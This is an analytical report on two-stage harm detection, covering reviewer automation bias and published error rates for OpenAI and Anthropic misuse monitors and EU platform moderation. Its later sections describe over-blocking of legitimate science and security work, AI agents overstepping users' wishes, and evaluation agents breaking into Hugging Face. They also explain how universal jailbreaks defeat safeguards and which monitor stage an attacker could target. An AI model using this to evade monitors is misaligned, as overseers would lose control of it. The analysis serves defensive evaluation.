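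The flags may have revealed real faults, or reviewers may have accepted false ones. Reviewers agreed with 75% of the product flags, yet only 46% of such flags were right in a separate test with blind labels. The reviewed ads probably contained more faults than the test scenes, and nobody labelled them blind, so the study doesn't show how much of the agreement was misplaced trust. Reviewers often overlooked faults that the machine hadn't flagged. In scenes that several reviewers saw with flags on screen, 26 of the 29 unflagged product faults were marked by only one reviewer each, compared with 30 of the 260 flagged ones.

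*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (2020) studies real moderation on Wikipedia. It estimates that flagging an edit made volunteer moderators more likely to revert it and made those reverts less likely to be undone. This could mean that moderators made better decisions, or that a second person deferred to the same flag.

Machine suggestions can also distort the labels that operators use to measure errors. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people sort quotations from community discussions by theme, some with suggestions from a language model. People who saw suggestions adopted them so often that the mix of labels changed. They worked no faster but felt more confident. When their labels were used as the reference, the language models' measured performance rose. Experts who label samples from a harm classifier should therefore not see the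 flagger's or the judge's decisions.

People differ in how readily they defer to a machine. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked tables of emissions data that an AI had labelled. Those with a favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected. Sceptics made more unnecessary corrections but were more accurate overall. The AI's accuracy on the first three tables had no effect on how people treated the next seven, so briefly showing reviewers a flagger's mistakes may not make them more careful.

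Professional moderators may be harder to sway. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, asked 25 Snapchat moderators to judge 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts came alone, a third with the policy rule they supposedly broke, and a third with tags on the offending words that explained the violation. The tags made moderators 7.4% faster, saving 1.3 seconds per post, but the policy rule made no difference to speed. Accuracy didn't change significantly, even on hateful posts with wrong explanations.

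But 90% of those posts broke the policy, so a moderator who judged every one a violation would have scored 90%, close to the best individual score of 92% on posts shown alone. The explanations were also right four times out of five. In the running example, an explanation of why a flagged item is harmful would be wrong at least 98% of the time. Moderators might stop reading such explanations, or lose time working out what was wrong.

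People's accuracy can depend on the kind of help a machine gives them. In *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026), 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. Everyone saw a verdict based on one demographic group's annotations. With no further help, participants matched the majority label of a larger group 49.8% of the time. Accuracy was 48.2% when they also saw a model's predicted label, although this was in theory the most informative help on offer. Adding written cues chosen to supply what the first verdict had missed raised accuracy to 60.9%.

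Showing the judge the flagger's score, as suggested earlier, therefore helps only if the judge weighs it sensibly. Guo and colleagues' result is a reason to show human judges evidence that the flagger didn't use, such as earlier messages in the conversation.

A flag that names the wrong category is a separate risk, because people easily accept a plausible but incorrect suggestion. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 members of the public, who chose the German legal provision that an illegal post violated. One group saw a single AI suggestion with a reason, another saw arguments for and against several provisions, and a third had no AI help. The table compares the two groups with AI help.

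| AI advice | Correct with a single suggestion | Correct with pros and cons |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

By these figures, the single suggestion gives better results only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. Near misses, where the AI suggested a closely related provision, did the most harm. The list of arguments took longer, with a median of 236 seconds against 204 when the AI was right, and it didn't make people more restrained. When the AI suggested an overly broad provision, 92% of those who saw pros and cons chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 82% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

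### Remedies

An operator can hide the machine's score and explanation, although the judge still knows that something flagged the item. Hiding them may lead the judge to mark less over time. In an exploratory analysis by Agarwaal and colleagues, one reviewer saw the same ads with and without flags. Without flags, the reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads but only 12% in the last 20, and the median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With flags, the reviewer's marks showed no such decline. One reviewer is very weak evidence, and the ads were already familiar the second time.

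A compromise is to let people search first and use the machine as a check. In the cancer-detection experiments, using the computer's cue as confirmation led to fewer misses than an automatic cue, with no increase in false alarms. It also led to fewer misses than an interactive mode (21% against 32%).

Inserting known targets has better support. Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection, software that adds fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells screeners afterwards. When Becker and colleagues tested the idea in a letter-search experiment with 32 people, inserting known targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms. The benefit depended on the inserted targets resembling the real ones. In another experiment, people looked for two different letters, and inserting only one of them did not improve detection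 of the other. Adding last year's threats to a moderation queue may therefore do little to help reviewers catch a new kind of harm.

The inserted targets made up a quarter of the trials. Filling a quarter of the example's queue in the same way would also take about 17,000 known harmful items and 280 extra hours, and would expose reviewers to all that material. Measuring a reviewer's recall takes far fewer items. If recall is 90%, 100 inserted items are enough to estimate it to within about 6 percentage points.

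Many other remedies have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forced delays and pairs of searchers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. False feedback that exaggerates people's misses can make them more willing to report a target, but Caruso and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which it made people too willing to call something cancer. False feedback also requires the operator to deceive its reviewers.

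The evidence on double review is mixed. One search study found that a second reader helped, and another found no benefit. *Venire* (2024) describes software that finds cases that moderators are likely to disagree on and sends them to several people. The software made decisions more consistent, though consistent decisions can still be wrong.

In the running example, the value of a second review depends on which items get it. Reviewing the 1,355 upheld items again would take about 23 hours. If both reviewers had to agree before removal, false confirmations would fall from 500 to 5, but 86 catches would be lost. Reviewing the 49,545 cleared items would take about 826 hours and recover up to 86 harmful items, but add nearly 500 false confirmations. These figures assume that the second reviewer has the same error rates as the first and makes independent errors. Real reviewers find many of the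 same items difficult, so both the gains and the losses would be smaller. The second reviewer should decide without seeing the first verdict.

### From the laboratory to paid moderators

Professional experience doesn't seem to protect against the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. Their estimate of the average effect may be too high, because smaller studies reported bigger shifts, a common sign of publication bias. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons also lacked the data needed for the analysis.

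The bigger difference is in the task. Becker and colleagues tracked eye movements and found that inserted targets helped people look in the right place but didn't reduce errors in which someone looked straight at a target and failed to recognise it. A moderator reading a two-line post will see all of it, so most mistakes are likely to be failures of judgement. Results from search experiments should apply better to long videos and conversations, where a reviewer can stop before reaching the harmful part.

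None of the moderation experiments described here varied how common harmful items were, and most of the participants were not professionals. An operator can test the effect of this rate on its own reviewers by giving them two queues with the same kinds of items, one in which 50% are harmful and one in which a more realistic 1.9% are. With 50 known harmful items in each queue, a drop in recall from 90% to 63% would be easy to detect. The second queue would need about 2,700 items, or 45 hours of review.

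## Published figures from AI companies' misuse monitors

OpenAI and Anthropic run classifiers to stop people from using their models to build weapons or attack computer systems. OpenAI publishes results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its new models, and Anthropic publishes them in research papers and announcements. Most of the figures describe a whole system, so readers can rarely tell whether the flagger or the judge made the errors.

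### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that scans all conversations with the three GPT-5.6 models. The flagger is a fast topical classifier that detects whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. The judge is a safety reasoner, like the one described earlier, that places the response in a taxonomy of threats. The system blocks responses that fall in a high-risk part of the taxonomy.

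A topical flagger sends harmless questions to the judge by design, so an attacker gains little at this stage by sounding innocent and would have to hide the subject. But the judge then has to read a lot of ordinary homework, medical advice and programming. The card doesn't include the escalation rate, so the size of that workload is unknown.

The flagger in GPT-5.6 consists of several classifiers. All three models use an updated version of the topical classifiers from earlier releases, and the two larger models, Sol and Terra, also use classifiers that read the model's internal activations. A flag from any of them sends the content to the judge. This rule raises both recall and false alarms. If two independent classifiers each caught 90% of harmful items and flagged 5% of harmless ones, together they would catch 99% and flag nearly 10%.

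For higher-risk uses, the activation classifiers also monitor Sol and Terra as they generate answers. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines it, then either blocks the rest or lets it continue. A false alarm usually causes only a short delay for the user, so OpenAI can make this flagger sensitive.

### Recall from end to end

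In 2025, OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 reported recall for each tier separately. The GPT-5.6 card, from July 2026, reported recall only for the two tiers together.

| Subject | Recall on prompts | Recall on generations | Overall recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

OpenAI deliberately made the test set difficult. It contains borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations that the company's investigators wanted the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour that had not yet appeared in real use. Subject experts and employees checked the examples. The monitor may well do better than these figures suggest on blatant requests, and worse on attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

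End-to-end recall is the product of the two tiers' recalls, so neither tier's recall can be below the overall figure. In cybersecurity, each tier must therefore catch at least 80.6% of the harmful items it receives. Either tier could account for all of the 19.4% that the system misses. The judge seems the more likely source, because it is easier to recognise that a conversation is about hacking than to decide whether it goes too far. OpenAI adds only that the judge performed comparably to the one for GPT-5.5.

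Overall recall is higher than the figure in either the prompts or the generations column, so it can't be an average of the two. It presumably counts an exchange as caught if the monitor catches either the prompt or the response. If so, the prompt check also missed 96% of the cybersecurity exchanges that the response check missed, compared with the 25% expected if the two checks made independent errors. In biology, the figure is about 50%, compared with an expected 12%. Checking the prompt as well as the response therefore helps noticeably in biology but hardly at all in cybersecurity.

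The card gives no false-positive rate for the monitor, so readers cannot calculate its d′. If the monitor wrongly blocked 5% of the harmless items in a comparable test, its recall of 80.6% would correspond to a d′ of 2.5. If it wrongly blocked only 0.1%, d′ would be 4.0, which would indicate a far better classifier.

The same gap makes another of OpenAI's figures hard to interpret. Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models, but either a better classifier or a lower threshold on the old one could produce that increase. OpenAI describes its approach as more conservative and lets users retry blocked prompts on less capable models, so a lower threshold probably accounts for at least part of the change.

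OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same two tiers and the same kind of test set, and again scores the tiers together. The smaller GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, use the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

### Many chances to catch an attack

OpenAI defends its system's 80.6% recall by arguing that serious cyberattacks take dozens or hundreds of turns, so an attacker has to get past the safeguards repeatedly. If each harmful turn had an independent 19.4% chance of getting through, an attack that needed ten of them would succeed about once in 13 million attempts.

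The weak point of this argument is its assumption that misses on different turns are independent. A universal jailbreak is a prompting method that works on many different forbidden requests, so an attacker who finds one can expect to get through on most turns. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for such jailbreaks automatically, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. The model completed 83% of the tasks with blocking switched off and 10% with the safeguards on. After OpenAI added further protections, this attack no longer worked at all.

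An attack on CyberGym can involve hundreds of steps, and one block may be enough to end it, so the drop from 83% to 10% doesn't mean that the monitor caught 88% of harmful steps. If a task takes 100 steps and each has an independent 2% chance of being blocked, the monitor stops 87% of tasks while missing 98% of the steps. A system can therefore score well on either the success rate for whole attacks or recall for single exchanges and poorly on the other.

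Outside testers had more success than one might expect from the final CyberGym result. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. It had help that real attackers lack, including the judge's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

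### Refusals as a separate layer

The chatbot is also trained to refuse dangerous requests, so a harmful request has to get past both the chatbot and the monitor. OpenAI trains the chatbot's biology refusals separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards, meaning to make them less likely to fail on the same requests.

How much this helps depends on how far the errors still overlap. In OpenAI's test of the model alone, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a safe response to 94.3% of the most severe biology requests. The monitor missed 5.2% of its own biology test set. If both rates applied to the same requests and the errors were independent, only about 0.3% of requests would get past both layers. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, 5.2% would. OpenAI measured the two layers on different test sets, so the figures can't narrow this range. Separate training removes one cause of shared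 errors, but a request that disguises its purpose well may still get past both layers.

Testing the layers separately can reveal failures that an end-to-end test hides. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing biological threats, tested OpenAI's latest flagship model before its release in November with different safeguards switched on and off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that, on a benchmark of requests for help with evading screening, every version of the model refused with all the production safeguards on, but an early version rarely refused with the biology classifiers off. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

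Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) points out a related change in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI found that the new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. In signal detection terms, a company can compensate for a loss of discriminability by lowering the refusal threshold, but the model will then usually refuse more harmless requests too.

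Outsiders can separate these effects when a test reports both kinds of error. SecureBio's BioTIER test did so for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra with their safeguards in place, and OpenAI published both error rates for the models alone. The table gives approximate values of d′ and c calculated from each test. For OpenAI's tests, "harmful requests stopped" means severe requests that received a safe response.

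| Test and model | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SecureBio, GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1.0% | 2.7 | 0.95 |
| SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% | 2.6 | 0.36 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 1.1% | 3.9 | 0.36 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 2.2% | 4.9 | −0.43 |

On SecureBio's test, Astra stopped more harmful requests almost entirely because it refused more readily. On OpenAI's test, it also became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The two tests used different requests, and SecureBio's results include the monitor as well as the model. SecureBio also counts an evasive answer as a refusal, and its scores don't show which layer stopped a request. The results therefore show at most that Astra's improved discriminability on OpenAI's test didn't carry over to SecureBio's.

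### Claude Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company set the threshold low because its tests showed that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. The low threshold let the company release the model for other uses while it improved the classifier. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

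Harmful and harmless work in biology can look very similar. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Someone who wants to cause harm can describe a dangerous task as vaccine or drug research.

The rule for setting a threshold shows when such a broad block makes sense. Suppose one biology question in 100,000 came from a person trying to build a weapon, and the classifier couldn't tell which one. Diverting all of them would be right if answering that one question did more than 100,000 times as much harm as giving one harmless user a weaker answer. That is plausible if the harm could be catastrophic. Fable's users also still get an answer, so a company can divert far more requests than it could reasonably refuse. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier generation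 of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic and that this limited how practical the system was to deploy.

The counterargument is that some of the harmless users are doing valuable work. Anthropic considers biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good, and it knew that the launch settings would frustrate legitimate users. Giving a student a weaker answer does little harm, but delaying drug research could do a lot. Treating every false alarm as equally harmful, by using a single average, hides that difference.

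In an outside measurement on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when questions diverted by the classifiers counted as failures. The difference is about 75 questions, and only 19 questions in the set are about biology, so most of the diverted questions must have been about chemistry or physics. Since these are exam questions, the result implies a false-positive rate of at least 38% on harmless but advanced science. The rate on everyday traffic would be much lower, because most people don't ask a chatbot questions like these.

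In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and cut biology-related diversions to the weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. The company first rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced new training data from those rules. The update mainly helps people with everyday health questions, students and healthcare professionals. Professional researchers gained little because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

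Three different changes could contribute to the 85%:

- The policy changed, so the classifier no longer aims to catch some questions that it was previously meant to catch.
- The threshold rose, so a question now needs to look more dangerous before the system diverts it.
- The classifier improved, so it gives harmless questions lower scores relative to harmful ones.

Anthropic's explanation includes elements of all three: new rules, a classifier boundary drawn closer to the harmful content, and a classifier that better grasps subtle differences. The published data can't show how much each change contributed.

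Suppose, using invented figures, that the launch classifier caught 99.9% of harmful biology questions and diverted 95% of harmless ones. An 85% cut would reduce diversions of harmless questions to about 14%. If Anthropic had achieved this only by raising the threshold, recall would have fallen to about 65% under the simple normal model. If recall had stayed at 99.9%, d′ would have risen from 1.4 to 4.2. Users would notice the same reduction in diversions either way. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, which makes a large loss of recall less likely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

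To settle the question, Anthropic would need to publish both versions' error rates on the same harmful and harmless questions, labelled under a single policy. If it scored each version under its own policy, it could count both as correct on a question that the old classifier diverted and the new one allowed.

### When the text isn't enough

Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier also has a low threshold. It blocks some harmless and low-risk requests as a precaution. Anthropic calls these requests the "safety margin" and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, though it would prefer to allow many of them. For low-risk work that could help either attackers or defenders, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, Anthropic expects to allow many prompts but still blocks a large fraction.

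A better classifier may not help with riskier tasks. A security consultant testing a client's network and a criminal breaking into it can send the same request. They differ in who is asking and whether that person has permission, but the text shows neither, so no classifier can separate them at any threshold. Anthropic therefore plans to block such tasks on Fable 5 until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust.

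OpenAI's programme for verified security professionals, Daybreak Blue, shows how much difference that extra information can make. OpenAI reports that, in a test of legitimate defensive tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of those that involved writing a program to demonstrate a software flaw. With Daybreak Blue access, it completed 92%. For simulated attacks that companies commission to test their own defences, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The standard safeguards stop most of this legitimate work, and they would probably still do so with a much better judge. Verification lets the company set a different threshold for a group in which harmful intent is much rarer, though it doesn't make the classifier more accurate. It also makes stolen accounts more valuable, and OpenAI requires individual members to use stronger account security.

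### Agreement with a stronger classifier

In an October 2026 self-assessment, Anthropic reported that its monitor flags 78% of what a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of high-priority cases, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% and 94% measure agreement with the stronger classifier, not recall, because that classifier also makes mistakes.

Suppose there are 1,000 harmful exchanges. The stronger classifier flags 800 of them and misses 200. It also flags 200 harmless exchanges, so it flags 1,000 in total. The monitor flags 780 of the 1,000 exchanges that the stronger classifier flagged. The table shows the monitor's lowest and highest possible recall.

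| | Lowest recall | Highest recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful exchanges that both flag | 580 | 780 |
| Harmless exchanges that both flag | 200 | 0 |
| Harmful exchanges that only the monitor flags | 0 | 200 |
| Monitor's recall | 58% | 98% |

In both cases, the monitor flags 78% of what the stronger classifier flags. The true figure is more likely to be near the lower end, because a weaker classifier will often misjudge the same exchanges that a stronger one misjudges. If Anthropic trained the monitor on the stronger classifier's labels, their errors could overlap even more.

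The 94% for high-priority cases is encouraging because those cases matter most, but it has the same weakness. If the stronger classifier also assigns priority, a dangerous exchange that it missed would be left out of the calculation. Blatant cases are also the easiest for both models to catch, so the models naturally agree most on those.

The false-positive rate also depends on the labels. If Anthropic counts a flag as false whenever the stronger classifier disagrees, it will count some of the monitor's correct flags as errors. At the running example's base rate, a 1% false-positive rate would mean that fewer than one flag in ten is correct, which is acceptable only if a judge checks the flags.

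Agreement is still useful for tracking changes. If the stronger classifier stays the same and the monitor's agreement with it falls from 78% to 60%, something has probably gone wrong. To turn the figure into recall, Anthropic would need human labels for a sample of the exchanges the stronger classifier flagged and a sample of those it didn't.

### Traffic that never reaches the flagger

Recall figures usually describe the items that a monitor examines. A monitor's recall is zero on any traffic that bypasses it, however well it does in tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a failure. A setting meant for internal use switched off the blocking of harmful biology content for contractors working with Anthropic's models. It also switched off the logging of flagged exchanges, so finding them later required going back to the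 raw transcripts. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model.

Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything that people had written in the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Like the self-assessment, this count depends on how well another model recognises harm.

OpenAI had a comparable gap in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the cause was missing coverage rather than a poor classifier. However, it is harder to show that a monitor will catch future attacks than that it would have caught a known one.

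An operator can include such gaps in its error budget as a third source of misses. If 2% of harmful items in the running example bypassed the flagger, 20 of the 1,000 would never reach either stage, and system recall would fall from 85.5% to 83.8%. That is a bigger loss than a one-percentage-point drop in the judge's recall would cause, and a better model at either stage would not recover those 20 items.

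### A system with figures for both stages

Anthropic has published rates for both the flagger and the full system in one case, a two-stage classifier that checks an AI agent's actions rather than a user's requests. The flagger is a fast filter, and the judge reasons more thoroughly about flagged actions. Neither stage receives the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead the classifier to approve a bad action.

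The company tested the system on 10,000 actions from real traffic, 52 real cases where an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it shouldn't go. The judge's rates in the table come from applying the product rules to the other two columns.

| Rate | Flagger | Judge, on flagged actions | Whole system |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False-positive rate on real traffic | 8.5% | 4.7% | 0.4% |
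| Recall on overeager actions | 93.4% | 89% | 83% |
| Recall on synthetic data leaks | 98.2% | 96% | 94.3% |

These figures show how the misses divide between the flagger and the judge, which OpenAI's end-to-end recall does not. Anthropic's system misses 17% of the overeager actions. The flagger accounts for 6.6 percentage points of that, or 39% of the misses, and the judge accounts for the other 61%. For data leaks, the flagger's share is 32%. In both cases, a perfect judge would prevent more misses than a perfect flagger. Anthropic accepts the loss of recall because the judge also removes about 95% of the flagger's false alarms. Without the judge, needless interruptions on one action in 12 would make the agent very tiresome to use.

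The most realistic test is also the smallest, with only 52 overeager actions, so its 17% miss rate has a 95% interval from about 8% to 30%. The synthetic test is much larger, but its invented leaks may be easier to recognise than real ones.

Anthropic also published two error rates for a classifier that looks for questions about nuclear weapons. It detected 94.8% of them in a synthetic test and produced no false positives. Overall accuracy was 96.2%, which implies that nearly three quarters of the test items were harmful. Such a test gives little information about false positives on real traffic, where almost everything is harmless. By the rule of three, even 1,000 harmless test items without an error would show only that the false positive rate is below about 0.3%.

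### Rates that are still missing

Working out what share of a monitor's blocks are correct also requires the base rate of harmful requests. OpenAI has a method that could help to estimate that rate. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the company had the model write new final responses to past ChatGPT conversations, and another system labelled the results. OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 in 100,000 responses would break its harassment policy. If the labeller wrongly marked just 5 harmless responses in 100,000, those errors would make up more than half of the total. OpenAI found that its simulated rates were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the rates in real traffic, but this doesn't test the labeller, which could make the same mistakes on both sets of responses.

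The figures for OpenAI's misuse monitor also come only from offline tests, whereas OpenAI (2026) evaluates its child-abuse image classifier on live traffic too. Live results would show what share of ordinary conversations the monitor escalates and what share it blocks. OpenAI could publish both without labelling any conversations or revealing anything about the test set.

Companies have reason to keep some rates private. An attacker who knew which stage caused most of the misses in cybersecurity would know whether to concentrate on disguising the subject to get past the flagger or on sounding legitimate to get past the judge. But attackers can also learn this by trial and error, and OpenAI's published overall recall already shows that about a fifth of its difficult cybersecurity cases get through. Companies that don't want to publish each stage's rates could give them to outside testers.

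The table lists the published rates. A dash means the company's figures don't include that rate, and an asterisk marks a value calculated from other figures.

| System | Flagger's recall | Judge's recall | System recall | Flagger's false-positive rate | Judge's false-positive rate | System false-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6, biology | – | – | 94.8% | – | – | – |
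| OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6, cybersecurity | – | – | 80.6% | – | – | – |
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ | – | – | – | about 5.5%* | at most 0.9%* | at most 0.05% |
| Anthropic's biology classifier for Fable 5 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic's monitor in the October self-assessment | – | – | – (78% agreement) | – | – | 1% |
| Anthropic's nuclear classifier, synthetic test | – | – | 94.8% | – | – | 0% |
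| Anthropic's classifier for agents, overeager actions | 93.4% | 89%* | 83% | 8.5% | 4.7%* | 0.4% |

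## Published figures from online platforms and child-abuse detection

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Since February 2024, it has required providers to report on their moderation at least once a year, including the accuracy and error rate of automated systems, according to the European Commission. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also break the accuracy figures down by language. The act doesn't define what counts as an error or specify which items a platform should test.

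Early transparency reports under the EU's Digital Services Act were hard to compare, so the European Commission introduced a common template, which took effect in July 2025 (*Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect*, 2025). Platforms use it to report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation, both overall and in each of the EU's 24 official languages. The first reports using the template covered the second half of 2025 and were due in late February 2026. The largest platforms report twice a year (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026).

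### What the platforms' rates describe

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the rates that eight social networks reported. The three rates together reveal something the platforms didn't report, which is how common harmful items were in the sample. If accuracy is A, precision P and recall R, then

harmful share = (1 − A) ÷ [(1 − R) + R × (1 − P) ÷ P].

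The numerator is the share of all items that the system got wrong. The denominator is the number of errors per harmful item, counting both misses and wrongful flags. For the whole system in the running example, the formula gives 0.0645% ÷ 0.645 = 0.1%, which is the correct base rate. The last column of the table shows the results for the platforms.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied harmful share of the sample |
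|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1.1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

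TikTok and Facebook seem to have measured different things. A sample that is 96% harmful can't be ordinary traffic, so TikTok probably tested its software on videos that something had already flagged or removed. Removing every video in such a sample would give a precision of 96%, only slightly below the 97.6% that TikTok reported. The same figures imply that the software wrongly acted on at least 40% of the few harmless videos in the sample.

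Nearly everything in Facebook's sample was harmless, so it looks much more like ordinary traffic than TikTok's does. Facebook's recall of 52% may be lower than TikTok's 93.8% simply because of how each was measured. Under the verification bias described earlier, a sample made up mostly of flagged items, like TikTok's, raises measured recall because it leaves out most of what the flagger missed.

YouTube's recall of 0.15% is too low to describe a working moderation system. YouTube may have counted every violation on the site but credited the software with only a narrow class of decisions. A system that never flagged anything would have matched its accuracy of 98.9% on the same sample.

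Snapchat's three rates can't all come from the same set of decisions. With a precision of 94% and a recall of 95%, accuracy can't fall below about 89%, even allowing for rounding, but Snapchat reported 84%. Perhaps it used a different sample for each rate or averaged the rates across countries in different ways. The other implied shares assume that each platform calculated all three rates from one sample.

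The platforms' breakdowns by language are also inconsistent. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, which hides how well their software handles a minority language.

### Flagging and review in the EU's data

The template's accuracy figures cover automated tools, so they don't measure the errors of human reviewers. They also don't show whether a "positive" means the tool sent a post to a reviewer or removed it, so a recall of 52% could describe either a flagger or software that removes posts with no second stage.

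The DSA's public database comes closer to separating the stages. For each decision to restrict content, platforms must report whether software detected the item and whether software made the decision. But the database covers only cases where the platform acted, so it contains no false dismissals and nothing the flagger missed.

The records are also inconsistent with the platforms' reports. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, although it supposedly made them on the day the content appeared. Pinterest's report describes very high levels of full automation, but 99% of its records describe manual detection followed by a partly automated decision, the reverse of the usual order in a two-stage system.

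Even the number of decisions is uncertain. YouTube reported about 30 million actions it took on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms, but the database contains only 170,000. Readers can't use an error rate to calculate the number of wrongful removals until the platform clarifies which total the rate applies to. For Facebook the two totals are close, at 172 million and 184 million. If 4% of the smaller total were wrong, as Facebook's reported precision suggests, it wrongly acted on nearly seven million items in six months. This calculation assumes that decisions involving people are as precise as automated ones.

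### What appeals reveal

The template also records how many users complained about a decision and whether the platform upheld or reversed it, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. A reversal usually means the platform has found a false confirmation. But the share of decisions reversed depends on who appeals as well as how many decisions were wrong.

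In the running example, the judge upholds 855 harmful items and 500 harmless ones. Suppose 20% of the users whose harmless posts disappeared appeal, along with 5% of the users whose posts were harmful. That makes about 143 appeals. If the second reviewer reverses 80% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones, there are 82 reversals. The operator could then publish either of two figures:

- 57% of appeals succeed.
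- The platform reverses 6% of its removals.

The true share of wrongful removals is 37%. The share of appeals that succeed is well above this because people with a good case appeal more often, and successful appeals as a share of all removals are well below it because most people never appeal. If the platform made its appeal form harder to find and appeals fell by half, the second figure would drop to 3% without any improvement in the judge.

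A low success rate is also ambiguous, because the first decisions may have been good or the second reviewer may have repeated the first one's mistakes. Repeated mistakes are likely if both reviewers use the same model or the second can see the first one's verdict. An operator could find out by sending a random sample of removals through the same appeal process, whether or not the user complained. In the example, if the reviewers made no mistakes, checking 400 random removals would find about 148 wrongful ones, enough to estimate the 37% to within about 5 percentage points.

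Appeals reveal little about misses. Under the DSA, someone who reported a post can complain if the platform leaves it up, so appeals can expose some false dismissals, but not harmful posts that nobody reported.

### Prevalence

Some platforms estimate how much harmful content gets through by having reviewers label random samples of what people see. This estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to harmful content. Pinterest's daily sampling, described earlier, produces such an estimate.

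Prevalence directly reflects misses because its sample doesn't depend on what the flagger flagged. In the example, 145 harmful items remain among the 998,645 that stay up. If every item got the same number of views, prevalence would be 0.0145%, or about one view in 6,900. If the harmful items got five times as many views as the others, it would be about 0.07%. Weighting by views makes sense for an operator who cares about exposure, since a threat that a million people read does more damage than one that nobody opens.

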